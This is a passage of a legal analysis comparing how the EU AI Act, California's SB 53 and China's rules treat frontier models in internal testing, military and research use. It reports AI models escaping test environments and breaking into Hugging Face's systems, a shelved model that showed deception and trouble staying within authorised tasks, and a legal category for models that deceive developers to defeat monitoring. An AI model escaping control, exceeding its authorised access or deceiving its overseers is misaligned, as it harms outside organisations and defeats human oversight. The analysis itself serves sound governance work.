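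But the test also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol had already been released in Europe. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market, so it does not exempt further tests of Sol. The duties to secure Sol and report serious incidents involving it applied during the test.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents also involved a mix of models, namely Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If that is right, Anthropic could use the Article 2(8) defence for only some of its tests.

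The Commission could therefore build a fairly strong case around the released models without ruling on the unreleased ones. It could also ask whether OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale. If so, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model. OpenAI has said that it never released the research model, but that does not establish whether the two share a pre-training run.

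### The October requests and the threat of formal cases

The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in August. By 12 October, Virkkunen had said that OpenAI and Anthropic had to supply information, in an interview reported by Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Several Chinese companies had also received requests, but Virkkunen did not name them. According to Euronews, the AI Office acted after it found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient.

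Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape, Constantin reports. In November the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

No formal case had opened by early December, and the decision could slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory fits the Commission's view that the duties start with training.

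### How lawyers and lawmakers disagree

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

A Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

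The comparison shows why a regulator would want this power, but not that the Act grants it. The Act's rules on models apply only if the developer has supplied the model to someone in Europe. A model that breaks out of a test may do harm there without having been supplied to anyone. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that nobody has yet settled how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. The Act's text gives much more support to the Commission's arguments about released models and shared pre-training runs.

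Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Lagodinsky shared this concern but said the Act needs an update if the exemption is that broad. His approach is safer because a regulator that stretches the definition of market placement risks losing its first major case, whereas lawmakers could write a duty for escaped models directly into the Act.

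Commentators also disagree about what the AI Office could do if the Act applies. Scannell told MLex that the office cannot restrict models on the European market and that its strongest tool is the fine. But Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Cornelißen explains. Scannell's point is stronger for models that were never released, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that is not on the market. Pandit mentioned another possible measure, cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem.

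### Internal use under SB 53

SB 53 is much clearer about internal use because it applies from the start of training, whether or not the developer has released a product. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing or using a frontier model as well as from deploying it.

Under the act, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to the company's own engineers is therefore not deployment, and neither is giving it to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer must publish a release report only when it deploys a model, so the public may never learn that an in-house model exists.

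Large frontier developers must also explain in their published framework how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must describe how they review those risks before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that skipped such a review would break its own framework and could face a penalty.

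The second duty is to send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. They are exempt from the state's public records law, so developers can write frankly about models they have not announced, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

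The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it carries out, and the act does not specify how many it must carry out or how thorough they must be. The framework fills part of this gap, but the developer writes that too, so a lab with a vague framework could send California very little without clearly breaking the law. Smaller frontier developers have neither duty, even if their internal models are just as capable.

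### Which incidents count before release

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents applies whether or not the developer has released the model. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
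- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the fourth kind can apply without actual harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, so a developer can test for dangerous behaviour without having to report every positive result.

The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured no one, and the damage was not on the scale the act defines as catastrophic, so the fourth category seems the most relevant. But California concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events and that lawmakers should expand them.

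That criticism is right about reporting, but SB 53 does reach internal models. OpenAI's framework has to cover them, and the state should receive a summary of any relevant risk assessment. However, a serious near miss can happen without triggering a report. Requiring developers to report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would close much of this gap, and officials could apply the rule without first deciding how close the model had come to causing a catastrophe.

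### What the Chinese exclusion leaves

China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A lab therefore does not have to file a model that is in testing or used only by its staff, run the content tests on it, or report a loss of control over it. If the lab later opens a chatbot to the public, it must assess that service before launch, but the assessment does not cover earlier internal use.

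The 2026 rules on ethics review are the most relevant of the other Chinese laws that apply to the lab's work, though the lab's own committee usually carries out the review.

China would treat an incident like the one at Hugging Face mainly as a network security problem. If a model in testing at a Beijing lab broke into a hospital's computers in Wuhan, the authorities could investigate both the lab and the hospital, because the Cybersecurity Law bans breaking into other people's networks and requires operators to protect their own. But the ban was written for people who attack networks, and it is uncertain how it would apply to a lab that had tried to contain its model.

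### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

In the EU, OpenAI's duties for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra depend on how it made the model. GPT-6 Astra already has a published training-data summary of the kind the Act requires for models on the EU market. If OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra by further training the same base, the Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model. The duty to assess and reduce risks would then also cover the shelved version, including any use by OpenAI's staff. The similar names are only weak evidence that the models share a base.

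If GPT-6.1 Astra came from a new pre-training run, OpenAI can argue that it never placed the model on the market and that Article 2(8) exempts its tests. OpenAI probably still had to notify the Commission, because it was planning a release and had very likely used more than 10^25 operations to train the model. If OpenAI later released a product built from the same run, it would place the model on the market, and the AI Office could then ask about the alignment tests that stopped the earlier release.

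California's rules apply more directly, assuming the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI does not have to publish a release report because it did not deploy the model, but its framework applies to any internal use, and it has to send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. Deception could be a reportable incident if it occurred in ordinary work, defeated OpenAI's controls and showed materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if it appeared in tests designed to look for it.

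China's Measures do not apply, and would not apply even to a lab in Beijing that shelved a model before opening it to the public.

### Models given only to chosen partners

Some labs give their most capable models to a few companies or public bodies before deciding on a wider release, particularly when the model is good at finding security flaws. Under both the EU Act and SB 53, sharing a model with even one partner can mean it no longer counts as internal.

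The EU Act sets no minimum number of customers. A lab that lets one bank in Paris use a model to check the bank's software has supplied the model for use in the EU, even if it refuses everyone else access. But the Commission's handbook on product rules does not treat handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. By analogy, a lab should be able to send an unfinished model to an outside safety evaluator without placing it on the market.

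Public bodies complicate this distinction. KFGO reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the EU access as part of a plan for cyber defence, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Testing alone probably does not place a model on the market. ENISA would look more like an ordinary customer if it used a model to defend its own networks under a contract with the lab.

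SB 53 draws a similar line. Making a model available "for the primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment. A partner that uses the model to protect its own software is using it for its own ends, even if it also sends the lab feedback. SB 53 would therefore require the lab to issue a release report before giving that partner access.

Whether China's rules apply depends less on the number of users than on how the lab chooses them. A chatbot open to anyone who joins a waiting list is probably a service to the public, even if the lab admits only 1,000 people in the first week.

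| Who receives the model | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank in Paris, for its own security work | On the market | Deployed | Outside the Measures |
| American companies only, for use in the United States | Not on the market, unless their products bring it to the EU | Deployed | Outside the Measures |
| Outside safety evaluators only | Probably not on the market | Not deployed | Outside the Measures |
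| Anyone in Shanghai who joins a waiting list | Not on the market | Deployed | Probably covered |

### Proposals for governing internal use

Pistillo's line between testing a model and putting it to work would be practical for regulators, since a lab normally decides when its staff may start using a new model and could record the date. It would also cover the months when a model writes a lab's code or helps train its successor. But it would not cover the 2026 attacks on outside organisations, which happened during testing, before the point at which Pistillo thinks the Act starts to apply.

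Küsters deals with testing more directly and asks the Commission to explain how labs should report serious incidents that occur in evaluations before release. The Commission could do this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate procedure. He compares the problem to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is good because labs run their most demanding tests before release, when they know least about what a model can do.

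An investigator would also reduce reliance on companies' own accounts. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI missed or played down early signs of it. But an investigator can only examine incidents that somebody reports, so the reporting duty has to be in place first.

Lagodinsky thinks a model becomes risky once the technology exists, even if the public can't buy it yet. The simplest way to put this into law would be to make the duty to report escapes depend on training compute, as SB 53 already does for its incident reports. The EU could still apply its other duties only to models on the market. A lab would then not need a copyright policy for an experimental model it deletes after a week, but it would have to tell the AI Office if that model attacked a company in Europe.

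## What do the military, security and research exemptions leave out?

The three regimes leave much military, intelligence and scientific use of AI unregulated, but a developer that also sells its model to the public gains little from this. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and models made only for scientific research. California's SB 53 leaves out risks from the US government's lawful activity but has no research exemption. China's Interim Measures cover only services to the public, so military use falls outside them without an exemption.

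### Military and security uses in the EU

Article 2(3) of the EU Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems that somebody supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, and it makes no difference whether a soldier or a private contractor does the work. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, explain how the word "exclusively" works in practice:

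| AI system | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Sold only to armies, for defence | No |
| Sold to armies and to police forces | Yes, and the provider must make sure it complies |
| Sold only to armies, then lent to the police | Yes, for the police work, and whoever uses it for that work must make sure it complies |
| Sold to the public, and also used by an army for defence | Yes as a product, but the army's defence use is exempt |

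A model sold to both armies and the public therefore remains an ordinary commercial model under the Act. Mistral, for example, sells chatbots and API access to anyone, and since December 2025 it has had a framework agreement to supply the French armed forces. Mistral still has all its duties for its public models, but these duties do not stop the army from using the models for defence.

Recital 24 explicitly brings dual-use systems under the EU's AI Act. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, says the Act does not explicitly address them, but that is true only of its articles. Systems that start out purely military are a bigger problem, because a police force that borrows one has to make sure it complies but may have none of the documents it would need to check.

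The limits of "national security" are also hard to draw. The Court of Justice of the EU defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance from terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts do not count. Ordinary police work falls under the Act, as does the work of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. If an intelligence service and a police force use the same software to track the same suspect, only the police have to comply with the Act.

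A December 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, argues that the AI Act's national security exemption conflicts with earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that EU privacy law applies to telecoms companies even when a state orders them to pass data to its security agencies. A similar ruling narrowing the AI exemption seems unlikely, because the court was interpreting a different law and Article 2(3) of the AI Act expressly extends the exemption to private companies.

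The scope of "military" is also unclear. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether the exclusion would extend to peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. The EU treaties treat such missions as part of defence policy, which supports exempting them. However, the Commission counts humanitarian work as a civilian purpose, so a peacekeeping force that used a targeting system to plan food deliveries would probably have to follow the Act for that use.

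### A version built only for a defence ministry

The military and national security exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both systems and models. Read literally, a general-purpose model is not exempt just because its only customer is a defence ministry. If a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it only to the Dutch defence ministry, the targeting system that the ministry builds on it is exempt. But the lab has supplied a model commercially in the EU and could have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

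A court would probably not go that far. Article 2(3) also protects the member states' powers over national security, and the EU treaties let a state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. The omission may also be an oversight, since lawmakers had no obvious reason to exempt a targeting system but regulate the model inside it. The lab would at least have a good argument against any duty that exposed military secrets.

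Labs usually make defence versions by fine-tuning a model they already sell, and the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model. A military contract therefore cannot take the underlying model out of the EU AI Act. The Commission has not published a clear answer on whether the lab must also tell the AI Office about the changes it made for a defence ministry. A sensible rule would cover the shared model but not the ministry's data and missions.

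### Research in the EU

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of ...", along with their output. The exemption aims to support innovation and respect scientific freedom (recital 25). For example, the Commission says researchers may study how people react to subliminal AI-generated messages, even though the Act bans products that use such techniques to cause significant harm. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply to the research.

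A general model does not become exempt when scientists use it. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff. If a European laboratory did the same, Claude would still not be exempt, because it is a commercial model that Anthropic did not build solely for science.

A university can lose the exemption too. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, an open-weight language model. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, close to two thirds of the EU's upper threshold. The licence allows commercial use, so the model's purpose is not solely scientific, and the universities published a training-data summary for the EU alongside the model. They could still argue that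 they were not acting commercially, but they could not rely on the exemption in Article 2(6).

### Government versions of American models

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for American national security agencies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models refuse less often when handling classified material, know more about intelligence and defence documents, and went through the same safety testing as its other models. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Gov earlier that year, but it is closer to a repackaged product. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a customised ChatGPT that runs on Microsoft's cloud with extra administrative controls.

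In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. A lawsuit made public more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on the risks of their own future models.

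The deals became contentious when the Pentagon wanted the models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without a ban on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other companies' models by September 2026. Anthropic had won in one court by then, and a second case was pending.

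OpenAI signed a contract with the Department of War in February 2026. The contract, as quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows use for "all lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The Pentagon apparently wanted fewer safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected that wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but later retracted this.

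### SB 53 and the federal government

SB 53 does not exempt military versions of models as such, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks, so it need not address the danger that the US military will lawfully use a model to kill people. Amendments added the exclusion, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

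Three other kinds of risk seem to remain:

- **Theft.** If a foreign spy steals a government version and uses it for a major cyberattack, the attack is not an activity of the US government.
- **Loss of control.** A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. That category does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion does not remove it, even if the model was running on a military network.
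- **Unlawful use.** The exclusion covers only lawful activity, though a developer would find it hard to judge the legality of a secret operation.

The act also does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract forbids OpenAI to reveal that a model exists, OpenAI does not have to publish a release report for that model, but its other duties under the act still apply.

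A contract that merely allows all lawful uses probably does not conflict with SB 53, which does not restrict what customers may do with a model. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a broader push by the US government for unrestricted use of AI for lawful purposes. A conflict could arise if a developer's framework promised certain safeguards and a federal contract required the developer to remove them. Breaking its framework would normally violate SB 53, but the contract would take priority, so a federal agency could waive a safeguard without telling California.

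The clause covers only contracts with a frontier developer. Anthropic has also supplied Claude to the military through the software company Palantir. A contract between the Army and Palantir is not literally a contract with a frontier developer, so a secrecy term in it might not release Anthropic from SB 53. A court might well overlook that distinction if national security were at stake, and federal secrecy laws would override SB 53 in any case.

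Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect American national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Universities and public laboratories under SB 53

SB 53 has no research exemption. It covers any "person" who trains a large enough model, but does not define "person". A private university such as Stanford would almost certainly count. Stanford's yearly revenue is far above $500 million, so training a model with more than 10^26 operations would make it a large frontier developer.

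It is less certain whether SB 53 covers the University of California, a public body. California courts hesitate to read general words such as "person" as covering the state's own bodies. In 2006 the state's supreme court held that public school districts were not "persons" that could be sued under the state's false claims law. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, defined "person" to exclude government bodies, but SB 53 dropped the definition. On the other hand, publishing a safety framework would hardly interfere with a university's public work. The act probably doesn't cover the university, but a cautious university would comply anyway.

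California's lawmakers had public research in mind, since SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster to be housed preferably at the University of California. New York's legislature explicitly exempted accredited universities for academic research in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025.

Federal laboratories have the hardware to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore in California, has about 44,000 chips that can each perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, it would reach the threshold in a little over two months. A private company runs the laboratory for the US Department of Energy, so the company probably counts as a person under SB 53. But much of its work would be lawful federal activity, its contract could override SB 53, and the US Constitution limits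 a state's power to regulate federal operations. California would therefore have little control over a model trained there.

### Research and military use in China

China's exclusion for research bodies is broader than the EU's because it doesn't require research to be a model's sole purpose. A university in Beijing can train a model partly for science and partly for a company's factories without following the Interim Measures, as long as it offers nothing to the mainland public.

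China's Data Security Law and Cybersecurity Law leave the rules for military data and networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A 2010 Chinese regulation on weapons quality requires independent testing of software that affects a weapon's performance or safety. Most of the military's rules on AI are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those rules address the risks of very capable models.

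There is some public evidence that the Chinese military uses commercial models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen procurement notices from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. In June 2025 an American official claimed that DeepSeek willingly helped the military. The procurement notices do not prove this, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and use them without the company's help.

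None of these uses requires a filing, even though DeepSeek has filed its public service. American open-weight models can also be used this way. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop it.

### One model with two defence versions

Suppose a San Francisco lab with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it to the public in America and Europe. It then fine-tunes a version to handle secret documents and refuse fewer requests, and sells that version to the US Department of Defense. A year later it sells a similar version to the German defence ministry.

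| Version | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | All duties of a systemic-risk provider | Framework, release report and incident reports | Nothing, unless the lab serves the mainland public |
| US defence version | No separate sale in the EU, but the underlying model stays covered | Framework and incident reports, plus a release report if the changes are substantial, all subject to the federal carve-outs | Nothing |
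| German defence version | The ministry's system is exempt, the underlying model stays covered, and duties for the military changes are unclear | Framework and incident reports, plus a release report if the changes are substantial, with no carve-outs | Nothing |

The carve-outs in California's SB 53 protect only the US government, so after the sale to the German army, the lab's framework has to cover catastrophic risks from the army's lawful use of the model. The lab also cannot redact a document solely to protect German national security, and would need another ground in the act, such as public safety or trade secrets.

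The lab can partly control whether it publishes a release report for either defence version, because its own framework describes which changes count as substantial. A framework that covered only new abilities would leave out a reduction in refusals, which could make a model much more dangerous.

A Hangzhou lab that sold one version of a chatbot to the public and another to the Chinese army would have to file only the public version. The military's own rules would apply to the army's version.

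### Are the exemptions justified?

The legal case for the military and security exemptions is strong. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so an AI Act that covered it might not have survived in court. California has even less power over the US military. Secrecy is also a practical reason, since a report on a military model's abilities or weaknesses would help an enemy.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, which reproduces the EU's official reasons, adds that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. This is less convincing for advanced models, because the laws of war restrict whom an army may attack and with what weapons but do not require a developer to protect a model against theft or to test whether it might escape human control.

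The main objection is that some of the most dangerous uses get no independent review. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Contracts show that the Pentagon relies partly on the companies to forecast those risks. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of one amendment to OpenAI's contract. Even developers may know little about how the military uses their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

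Contracts can replace some of this review. OpenAI keeps its own safeguards, has security-cleared staff on the project, and says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. But a supplier that insists on its limits can lose the customer, as Anthropic did, and the public cannot see whether the limits work.

Lawmakers could narrow the exemptions without supervising military operations. The dangers of theft and loss of control come from the model itself, and a regulator could assess them without knowing which targets an army has chosen. Inspectors with security clearance could check how a lab protects the defence version of a model and whether it has tested how that version behaves with fewer safeguards. In the EU, these inspections would work best as a voluntary arrangement with defence ministries, because a binding rule would revive the dispute over national security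 powers.
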